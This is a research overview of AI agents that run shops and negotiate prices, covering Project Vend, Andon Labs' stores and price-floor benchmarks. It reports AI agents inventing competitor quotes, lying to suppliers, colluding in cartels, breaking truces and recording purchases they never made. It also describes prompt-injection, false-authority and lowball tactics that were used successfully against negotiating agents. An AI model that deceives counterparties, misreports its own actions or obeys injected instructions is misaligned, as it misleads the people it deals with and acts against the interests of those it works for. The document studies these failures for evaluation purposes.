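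Meta's Sentinel only checks Muse's actions against the user's permissions, whereas Seymour judged whether each favour was a good idea. Seymour's record is therefore evidence against supervisors that can be persuaded to make exceptions, but weaker evidence about checkers that can't make any, such as a hard limit on price.

### Tricks that worked on both agents

Customers who meant to cause trouble still succeeded in the second phase, some by claiming authority they did not have. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion, and Claudius believed him without evidence. It then confused naming the chief executive with electing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to take the post back for Seymour.

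Other customers presented bad deals as clever ones. An engineer proposed that the shop fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Seymour had found, the shop would have owed $60. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts in onions. Staff also tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

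A bystander stepped in to help the shop in the onion case, and the same thing happened when Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague in the same chat pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. On Facebook Marketplace, the agent and the buyer are usually alone in the conversation, so nobody else can object.

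### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and tested it less, so the company lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic had no control over the customers there or what they would publish. The reporters tried both the first-phase and second-phase versions of the shop.

PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. Their pressure was partly political. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore describes how they convinced the agent to start "a sort of socialist revolution" in which it handed out its goods. That argument had nothing to do with the goods or their value, so it gave a shopkeeper who wanted a profit no reason to give in. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine*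 (2025), a note on the radio station's interview with Joanna Stern, the columnist who led the trial, concludes that such a bot will lose its owner "a whole lot of money".

The reporters wanted free goods and a good story, and a newsroom has many people who can try one idea after another. Their success shows that a determined group could empty the shop, but not how often an ordinary buyer would get a ruinous price. Anthropic published no figures comparing the two arrangements in the newsroom, so it is unclear from the trial whether the supervisor and the better records slowed the reporters down.

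Anthropic's customers were unusual too. They knew they were dealing with an AI model, many of them worked on such models, and they enjoyed bargaining with it as a game. They shared a chat with it, so when one person got a discount, the others could cite it to ask for the same. Marketplace buyers normally wouldn't know what the agent had conceded to someone else. They also have less time to spare, but they keep the money they save, and a private seller with one item has no other sales to make up for a bad one.

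No human shopkeeper faced the same customers for comparison, each arrangement ran only once or in a few places, and Anthropic has since replaced the models. The experiment is best taken as proof that certain failures happen with real goods, including failing to keep a resolution, and that an AI supervisor of the same kind may not catch them.

### AI-run shops in 2026

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a third phase, but Andon Labs has kept going. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the machine in Anthropic's office did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he didn't think humans could do much better after a year. Petersson promotes the idea of AI-run companies, so his claims need figures to support them, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, gives none.

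The same article describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to make an Andon Labs agent called Vendo misbehave while it was buying supplies for a conference in June 2026. Vendo refused to get them firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too. This looks better than Claudius's response to the invented vote. However, the requests were for goods a cautious model would refuse to buy anyway, and Vendo was buying for its users, so the test doesn't show whether it would have defended a selling price.

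Vendo did worse at managing many orders at once. With dozens of requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson admitted that it does well with a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. An agent selling for someone could easily overcommit if it had the same weakness.

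Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. Luna runs on a Claude model and started with $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders say they want to learn what such an agent can't do, not make a retail profit. Citing Bloomberg, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that the shop lost about $13,000 early on and that Luna estimated it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. It was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop's rent was $7,500 a month and it had hardly any customers, so its losses are weak evidence about bargaining.

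In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it. This was more than a year after Claudius dropped its plan to end discount codes, and Luna, which ran on a later Claude model, still had trouble keeping track of its own rules.

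A newer model did not fix the problems at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm either. In summer, its agent, Mona, saw unsold pastries going to waste and stopped ordering any fresh food, which reduced waste at the expense of sales. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that in November, after an upgrade to a newer OpenAI model, the display case was still empty, customers were walking out and the café still made no profit.

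### Do newer models hold their prices better?

In simulations, newer models are far better at making money. Andon Labs had developed a simulated vending business before Project Vend, and early models sometimes collapsed in it. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, declared the business closed and then sent emails protesting that it was still being charged fees. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 began a harder version with $500 and finished the simulated year with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives that figure as the result of a contest between three models, but by TechFeed's account GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest with about $7,400.)

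Success there doesn't extend to every simulated business. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the agents did worse than a simple program that follows fixed inventory rules.

The models that earn the most have also shown the opposite fault to Claudius's. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across six runs of the competitive version, Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds and invented quotes from competitors when negotiating with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces with rival machines. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Claude model that also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. The trend is not steady, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, which came out before both,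 took part in price cartels less often than its predecessors but also earned less.

These results suggest that a model with a strong enough instruction to make money can stop giving in so easily, but they don't show that it would hold a price against a persistent buyer. The simulation scores a model only on its final balance, and much of the haggling is with suppliers, from whom the model is seeking a lower price. Futurism notes that some of those suppliers try to exploit the model, but the simulation has no newsroom staff who spend weeks looking for its weaknesses.

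Firmness of this kind would create a new risk for a private seller, because the agent might lie to defend its price. Refusing to sell the coffee grinder for less than $75 is part of the agent's job, but if it tells the buyer that somebody else has offered $80 when nobody has, it is lying in the seller's name.

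## Selling below cost in tests of negotiation between agents

Claudius had no price floor. To measure how often a seller agent goes below a floor, researchers have to set one and run hundreds of negotiations, which is affordable only if another AI agent plays the buyer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents this way on sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. The best models sold below cost in at most about 1 in 200 negotiations, and the worst in about 1 in 13.

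Three studies from 2026 tested other models, most of them newer, but they measured different things. Only one reports how often sellers sold below their floor.

### A car that nobody should sell

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 real products with their retail prices. Dealers rarely publish what they pay, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate each product's wholesale cost. Rough estimates are good enough because the test is whether the agent keeps to the number in its instructions.

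The seller agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost. The researchers told it to get the highest price it could and never to sell below wholesale cost, so any sale below cost violated this price floor. The buyer agent knew the retail price and had a budget it was not allowed to exceed. It opened the conversation, and the two agents took turns for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o picked out the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, had refused or wanted to go on. The seller could turn down an offer but had to keep answering until the buyer left.

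The tests used five budgets for each product. One product is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596.

| Budget | How it is set | For the Camry | Prices that break no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% above retail | $32,394.00 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995.00 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and cost | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
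| Wholesale | Wholesale cost | $21,596.00 | $21,596 only |
| Low | 20% below cost | $17,276.80 | None |

Suppose that a buyer with the low budget opens at $15,000. The conversation is invented, but the limits are real. The seller asks for $25,500, the buyer goes up to $17,000 and the seller comes down to $22,000. The buyer then writes that it has only $17,276. This is true, so the agents have nothing left to bargain over, and the seller should refuse until the buyer leaves.

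If the seller gives in at $17,000, it loses $4,596. If the buyer gives in at $22,000, the seller makes $404 but the buyer goes $4,723.20 over budget. They might also split the difference, as people on eBay often do, and agree on $19,500. The seller would then lose $2,096 and the buyer would go $2,223.20 over budget, so both agents would have disobeyed their instructions.

Setting the buyer's budget below the seller's cost gives the clearest test, because any sale then breaks at least one side's limit. With the other budgets, a deal can stay within both limits, and a low price may only mean that the seller bargained badly. The seller agent can't tell which situation it is in, since a buyer who can't pay more writes much the same messages as one who doesn't want to.

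### Violations by model

Zhu and colleagues ran the test with nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Each model sold to and bought from all nine, including itself, using 50 of the products at each of the five budgets, for a total of 2,250 negotiations per model in each role. The rates below are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. The counts are approximate because they come from multiplying the published rates by 2,250.

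| Model | As seller: sold below cost | As buyer: went over budget |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.31% (7) | 2.98% (67) |
| o3 | 0.46% (10) | 2.73% (61) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50% (11) | 1.69% (38) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71% (16) | 2.18% (49) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87% (20) | 0.53% (12) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.79% (40) | 0.36% (8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.14% (48) | 4.78% (108) |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.75% (129) | 6.25% (141) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.91% (178) | 11.76% (265) |

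The sellers' rates look small partly because four of the five buyer budgets allowed a legitimate deal. OpenAI's o4-mini sold below cost 7 times, always to buyers with the low budget. It met 450 such buyers, so it sold below cost in 1.6 percent of the cases where a deal required a violation.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, failed more broadly. It sold below cost to almost 18.5 percent of the low-budget buyers, or about 83 of them, but more than half of its below-cost sales went to buyers who could have paid the full cost. Pressure from buyers with too little money can't explain those sales, and the model may simply have lost track of the cost.

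Buyer agents went over budget more often than seller agents went below cost in seven of the nine models. That is surprising, because the buyer's instructions contained the limit three times and the seller's only once. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all these violations fell among the 1,350 negotiations with the three lower budgets. Qwen2.5-7B overspent in almost 20 percent of those. (Zhu and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5 overspent in more than 10 percent of all cases, but their table has 6.25 percent.)

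A model's record as a buyer is a poor guide to how it will sell. Of the nine models, GPT-4o-mini overspent least often as a buyer, but it sold below cost almost six times as often as o4-mini, which did so least often. As a buyer, o4-mini overspent eight times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

Some agents have good records partly because they close few deals, which gives them few chances to sell below cost. GPT-4o-mini and o3 closed fewer sales than average at every budget.

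Other negotiations stalled, reaching round 30 without a deal or a refusal. Zhu and colleagues found this mainly among weaker buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price. The scoring treats a stall as a rejection, so a seller that was still undecided in round 30 gets the same credit as one that refused clearly from the start.

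### What a weaker model costs its seller

Most sales by a weak model break no limit, but they still earn the seller less than a stronger model would. Over the same set of products and buyers, most models earned about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models made many sales at thin margins. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but made too few sales.

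The discount depended more on which model was selling than on which was buying. The average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by as much as 14.9 points between seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Zhu and colleagues measured this gap in 39 cases in which all the pairings they compared had reached a deal. The buyer got 6.11 percent off the retail price when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, and 17.35 percent off when DeepSeek-R1 bought from GPT-3.5. On the Camry, those discounts would mean prices of $25,346 and $22,311, and the seller's profit would fall from $3,750 to $715.

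The paper's 14.13 percent loss for the GPT-3.5 seller is the fall in the average payment. The cost of the goods stays the same, so profit falls by a much larger percentage. A weak buyer facing a strong seller lost less, paying about 2 percent more than a strong buyer would have. The average payment in these cases was over $1.2 million, so real estate dominates the dollar figures and the discounts are the better guide for ordinary goods.

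Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam also tended to bargain better, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation with model size was much weaker. Both figures are rough because so few models were tested. Anthropic later looked for the same gap between strong and weak agents in Project Deal, where agents traded real goods.

### Hidden limits and one difficult buyer

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) is the best follow-up on price floors. Its products came from Craigslist listings and Amazon price histories, and are closer to what private people sell. Each agent had a secret price limit and didn't know whether a deal was possible.

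Bergemann and colleagues also fixed a weakness in the earlier test, which relied on GPT-4o to recognise offers in free conversation. Their agents could chat, but made and accepted offers as numbers through a separate tool.

Five models each acted as the seller against all five models, including itself, over 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. Each model was the seller in 1,000 of these negotiations. GPT-4.1 went below its limit in 23 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7, DeepSeek-V3 in 6 and o3 in none. Where a legitimate deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1 percent of cases.

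Across all the sellers, o3 was the buyer in 50 of the 55 floor violations. GPT-4.1 broke its floor in 23 of its 200 negotiations with o3 (11.5 percent) and never did so with the other four buyers. All 19 violations by Gemini 2.5 Flash were also against o3.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to o3's aggressive opening offers, but their measurements fit its slow concessions better. In negotiations where a deal was possible, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened lower than o3 as a buyer, but o3 raised its offers more slowly than any other model. A buyer that barely raises its offers may be harder for an agent to refuse than one that starts very low.

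In this test, sellers broke their limits more often than buyers, who did so in at most 0.4 percent of the negotiations where no deal was possible within both sides' limits. The earlier test found the reverse. The two tests differ in their instructions, who names the first price and how agents make offers, so neither result shows that one role is harder for language models in general.

Sellers again differed widely in how much they earned. Where a deal was possible, o3 captured 77 percent of the money between the seller's cost floor and the most the buyer would pay, while DeepSeek-V3 captured just under half. For the coffee grinder, with a floor of $69.77 and a buyer willing to pay $85, those shares would mean a price of about $81.50 for o3 and $77.32 for DeepSeek-V3. o3 opened at about three times its floor and then came down quickly. It also closed more sales than any other seller, so its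 high opening price didn't drive buyers away.

### Training an agent to close deals

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to negotiate. This experiment is relevant to the suspicion that agents give way because of their training.

In the first stage, the models learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. In the second, they practised against GPT-4.1 and received a reward that grew with their share of the gain from a deal. This part of the reward was zero both for walking away and for selling below the floor, so a model can't learn from it that selling below the floor is worse than not selling. It does learn that it can earn this reward only by closing a deal.

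The smaller model originally sold below its floor 16 times in 400 negotiations with o3-mini where no deal was possible. It did so once after the first stage of training and 26 times after the second. The larger model never did so more than once in 400, so this kind of training doesn't affect every model equally. Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising sales below the floor during training, which might avoid the problem, but they have not tested this.

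Holding out also meant losing sales. After the first stage, the larger model closed only 49 percent of the possible sales to GPT-4.1, down from 97 percent. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private, no voluntary procedure without outside money can secure every worthwhile trade. But a seller agent that loses half of its possible sales is of little use to someone who wants to clear out a garage.

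### Do newer models keep to their floors?

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested more recent models on 111 tasks, from one buyer and one seller haggling over a used phone to markets with several of each. Every agent had a private limit in its instructions. In the main test, each model played both buyer and seller and did each task once.

| Model | Deals closed | Ran out of time | Price proposed out of bounds |
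|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3% | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

The last column counts proposals outside the acceptable range, whether or not a sale followed, and doesn't separate sellers from buyers, so it isn't a rate of sales below the floor.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 closed a deal within the permitted range in all 111 tasks, so every task must have allowed such a deal. AgenticPay therefore omits the most revealing test, whether an agent walks away when no acceptable deal is possible. Even with these perfect scores, the true violation rate could be as high as about 2.7 percent.

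In AgenticPay, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, used up all 20 rounds of negotiation in almost half its tasks. In more than 40 percent of the failures by the two open models, the sides had come within $5 of each other. Two Qwen3-14B agents negotiating a software subscription were only $1 apart, at $8,700 and $8,701, and still needed another exchange. A selling agent that behaves this way protects its minimum price but loses sales over very small differences.

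The third newer benchmark, AgoraBench, measures how well buyers do. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces its nine market settings, which include monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. The benchmark scores buyers on savings, how far they move the seller from the asking price and whether they get the product they wanted. On these measures, a sale below the seller's cost counts as an excellent result. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their work is mainly about buyers, and it doesn't show whether newer sellers keep to their minimum prices.

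AgoraBench suggests that a seller agent can reveal its secret floor through the size of its concessions, even if it never states the floor in a message. Oh and colleagues taught buyer agents to estimate the seller's cost from how it lowered its price. One buyer inferred from a large concession that the cost was probably close to $400. Agents that bargained this way usually scored better on the benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score rose from 1.85 to 2.03 when it was buying a single product from DeepSeek-V3.2.

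GPT-3.5 sold below its floor eight times as often as GPT-4.1, so models have improved between generations. But size matters as well as age. Qwen3-8B, a small model, came out after GPT-4.1, and before any special training it sold below its floor in 4 percent of the negotiations where no deal was possible. A seller who uses a small model because it is cheap or runs on her phone can't assume that it will stay above her floor just because it is recent. None of the four studies tested a model as recent as Claude Opus 5, and there is no rate of sales below the floor for the newest models they did test.

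### From a simulation to a real listing

In all these tests, the agent received its minimum price, so the tests measure whether it obeys that limit but not whether the limit is right. A private seller's agent may have to calculate the minimum itself, accounting for the platform's fee.

The price floors were also only text in the instructions. A limit enforced by software would have stopped all of the roughly 460 below-cost sales that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Bergemann and colleagues could have added one especially easily, because software in their test already receives each offer as a number, but they wanted to see what the models would do without it.

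Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to refine their instructions because they wanted to observe the models' own behaviour, so better instructions might have lowered the rates. Bergemann and colleagues wrote much more elaborate instructions, which required the agent to recall its limit and calculate the result before each decision, but GPT-4.1 still gave way to o3 in more than a tenth of the hopeless cases.

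The largest uncertainty is about the buyers. Both teams acknowledge that their simulations may not match real negotiations, and Zhu and colleagues plan tests that involve people. AI buyers may be more persistent than most humans. Most eBay buyers whose offers were refused made no second offer, while the simulated buyers could continue for 10 to 30 rounds. But the buyer agents had no instructions to use threats or false authority, so deliberate manipulation needs separate tests. The results with o3 also suggest that averages can mislead, because a seller agent that looks safe against four buyers may be unsafe against the fifth.

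Most of the simulations had one buyer for each item, whereas a real seller can often refuse a low offer because somebody else is interested. AgenticPay includes tasks with several buyers and one seller, but the competition didn't reliably raise the seller's score. Compared with single-buyer tasks, the score rose by almost 9 points out of 100 for Gemini 3 Flash, stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and fell by 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

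More buyers also mean more attempts to get a price below the minimum. Suppose that six people who can't or won't pay the minimum write to the agent about the seller's only grinder, and that each has the same independent chance of getting it for less. If the agent gives in to 2.3 percent of such buyers, as GPT-4.1 did on average, the chance that the grinder sells below the minimum is 13 percent. If all six bargain as well as o3, the chance is 52 percent.

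## Which bargaining tactics work on AI agents

Researchers have also tested AI agents against manipulation, such as false deadlines and hidden commands. In the one test that compared such tactics directly, messages disguised as instructions did the most damage, while invented deadlines and rules had almost no effect. Some of the agents in these experiments were buying, so not all of the results apply to agents that sell.

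### A contest of written instructions

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a contest in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with one another. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants. The version later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

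Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp and then a used table. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale was about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental contract and job offer involved several terms, and both sides could gain by giving way on the terms they cared about less.

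The organisers scored each agent on the value it won for itself, the value the two sides created together, the impression it left on the other side and the number of turns it needed. The opposing agents rated the impression, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of people who bargained with the agents.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Warm agents reached deals more often in every scenario, and in the rental and job negotiations they also gained more overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

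These results are compatible because a failed negotiation earned nothing. In an invented example, a warm agent sells the coffee grinder in nine negotiations out of ten at a gain of $6 each, and a dominant agent sells it in six out of ten at a gain of $8 each. The warm agent earns $54 in total and the dominant one $48. But a private seller with one grinder and several interested buyers loses little when one of them walks away, so the dominant agent may suit her better. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, an MIT Sloan press release, says that warm agents consistently outperform ruthless ones, but that may not hold for a seller like her.

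The tones weren't assigned at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have known more about negotiation. The analysis also doesn't separate buyers from sellers. The evidence on dominance has changed too. The 2025 manuscript found no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal, but Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to deadlock.

The overall winner relied on preparation. Its instructions required the agent to work out its goals, an acceptable price range, a walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to hide these notes from its opponent. The agent closed 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value won and the 97th for the impression it left.

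### Seven tactics against the same agents

Participants in the contest could mix tactics freely, so its results can't isolate the effect of any one tactic. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) used a more controlled design, with 252 situations in which an agent negotiates for a person. Each situation had seven versions that differed only in the other side's tactic. A fixed program decided the other side's offers, so every agent faced the same opponent.

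The agents were 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each had a limit it must never cross and a range in which it had to ask its principal before accepting. An agent succeeded in a negotiation only if it reached the right outcome without crossing the limit, skipping a required approval or revealing private facts, including the limit. The best model succeeded in 75 percent of negotiations and the worst in 6 percent. The table gives averages over all the models, with changes in percentage points from the cooperative version.

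| Tactic | Success rate | Change in success | Change in negotiations with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cooperative) | 38% | – | – |
| Very low opening, slow concessions | 30% | −7 | +6 |
| Claiming that an offer is final | 29% | −9 | +3, possibly chance |
| Asking for private facts or the limit | 35% | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | 37% | 0 | +1, possibly chance |
| False authority | 38% | +1, possibly chance | 0 |
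| Prompt injection | 25% | −12 | +16 |

Only 14 of the 252 situations are sales of a used item, and Liu gives no separate results for them. Most of the others resemble a sale, since in 12 of the 18 kinds of situation the agent tries to raise an amount, such as a refund or a fee. The larger gap is that the test left out the leading commercial models.

### Low opening offers

Researchers have tested low opening offers on seller agents more thoroughly than the other tactics, and these offers lower prices. In Liu's test, combining a low opening offer with slow concessions reduced success for 16 of the 17 models, but either could be responsible.

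*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that buyer agents using a method called TMI opened lower and paid less than agents using ordinary reasoning. Their opening offers were lower by 3.74% of the asking price. They then raised their offers more, but the agreed price was still lower by 1.95% of the asking price, about half the initial difference. For a grinder listed at $90, that means opening $3.37 lower and paying $1.76 less. TMI may have changed other things about how the agents bargained, so the lower opening may not account for the whole saving.

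The outcome also seems to depend on who makes the first offer. When Oh and colleagues had agents negotiate over a camera, the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. In simulated supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the final terms followed the opening offer less closely when the seller made it. A seller agent that makes the first offer therefore gains some influence over the price but doesn't determine it.

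Developers can also train a buyer agent to exploit this. In a transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer opened very low and got an item for $30 that had cost the seller $23.24. The buyer could have paid $56, so the seller got about a fifth of the possible gain. In its private reasoning, the seller agent first mistook an offer of $25 for one below its cost, then corrected itself. A seller agent this unreliable at comparing numbers needs a calculator as well as a firm approach to bargaining.

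Sellers can defend against low offers by opening high themselves. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 agents won a larger share of the gain as sellers than as buyers, and the three with the largest advantage also opened highest as sellers. Sellers can also answer a low offer with the asking price. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller with a cost of $18.75 whose three buyers opened at about $10. When the seller replied to one of them with its list price of $34.99, that buyer immediately raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00. The new offer was still below cost, but it showed that the first had not been the buyer's limit.

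### Claims that the seller can't check

Buyers often claim that they can't pay more, and a seller agent has no way to check. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how much agents mislead each other about their limits and how much they believe each other. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same model, bargained for up to six rounds over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and a deal that benefited both was always possible. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

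In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2 rated the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity on a scale from 0 to 4. Informed buyers scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The sellers facing them scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

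This trust didn't cost the sellers money. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, sellers won 62 to 68 percent of the gain from the deal, depending on the model. When only the seller knew, it won 28 to 42 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a grinder with a floor of $69.77 and a buyer willing to pay $85 would sell for about $80 in the first case and about $74 in the second.

Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, because knowing the other side's limit should be an advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side asked for more because it didn't know how little room there was, and that the informed side then conceded towards that demand. However, one sentence in their methods defines the two conditions the other way round from the rest of the paper. If that sentence describes the actual runs, the result would match the theory. When neither side knew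 the other's limit, as in most private sales, the two sides split the gain roughly evenly, with the seller getting 46 to 60 percent.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer and matched it against an untrained seller. When the buyer knew the seller's limit, training lowered the price by about 45 percent of the available gain, which would be almost $7 on the grinder. Training also lowered the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35 points, although nobody had rewarded the model for lying.

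Claims of false authority, such as an invented rule that caps the price, had no measurable effect in Liu's test, although Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeper, did treat an employee's invented vote as real. Fake credentials have also misled buyer agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which some agents choose restaurants or building contractors for customers and other agents represent the businesses.

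In the manipulation test, some businesses' descriptions contained fake certificates, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or a basic or strong prompt injection. An honest description served as the control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, while the small models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent more payments to businesses with fake certificates and reviews.

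All the attacked agents were buyers. If a fake certificate can influence a model's choice of restaurant, a buyer's fake credentials may also influence it when it sells a grinder, but that is an inference. None of these experiments tests the false competing price on its own, where a buyer claims to have seen the same item for less elsewhere. Marketplace buyers can easily tell this lie, and its effect on a seller agent is unknown.

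### Urgency and emotional appeals

Liu tested false urgency with an offer that was supposedly about to expire, although later offers were better. The tactic had no measurable effect on the agents. No 2026 experiment appears to test a buyer's time pressure on agents that sell goods, apart from the few used-item sales pooled into that result.

Language models do respond to urgency that doesn't come from a buyer. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested negotiations with a real time limit. Agents closed more deals when the test software reminded them at every turn that the deadline was near than when it showed them the seconds remaining. Because those reminders came with the agents' instructions, the result is weak evidence of how agents respond to a buyer who claims to be waiting outside with cash. BazaarBench, a simulated marketplace,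 examines deadlines set by the agent's own principal.

None of the experiments tested a hard-luck story on a seller agent. The closest evidence comes from the MIT contest, where friendly agents were more likely to get a deal but didn't get better terms. This suggests a buyer's friendliness alone doesn't lower the price much. Claudius's customers combined so many approaches that nobody can tell how much emotional appeals contributed to their discounts.

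### Persistence and the first acceptable offer

In Liu's test, agents facing a stubborn opponent seem to have missed deals they should have got more often than they gave in. When the other side claimed that its offer was final, success fell by 9 points, while violations rose by only 3, a rise that may have been chance. When the other side was a private person, the claim was a bluff, and two firm refusals were enough to defeat it. A seller agent should therefore refuse more than once before it treats a buyer's offer as final.

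These negotiations lasted at most ten turns, so they can't show what happens when a buyer returns every day for a week. The only evidence here on that is Project Vend, where persistence often succeeded. Within a single negotiation, a buyer that barely raises its offers may also be hard to refuse, as with o3 in the price-floor tests.

A seller agent could also lose money by accepting an offer too soon. In Bansal and colleagues' market, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent when hiring contractors. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims well, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

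Taking the first proposal did not hurt the customer if the proposals were equally good, but an agent with this habit would miss a better one that came later. A seller agent that behaved the same way would sell the grinder to the first buyer who offered the minimum price, even if others were about to bid. Nobody has tested this on sellers in Magentic Marketplace, where only the customers' agents choose between proposals. A seller could guard against selling too early by telling the agent to collect offers until a set time.

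### How agents give away the floor

Agents reveal their secret limit far more often than they agree to a deal beyond it. In Liu's test, models revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model, and broke it in 1 to 26 percent. Revealing it was the more frequent failure for 16 of the 17 models.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found the same fault in seller agents. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. Yet o4-mini had the best record as a seller in Zhu and colleagues' price-floor test, so an agent that is good at obeying a price limit can still be bad at keeping it secret.

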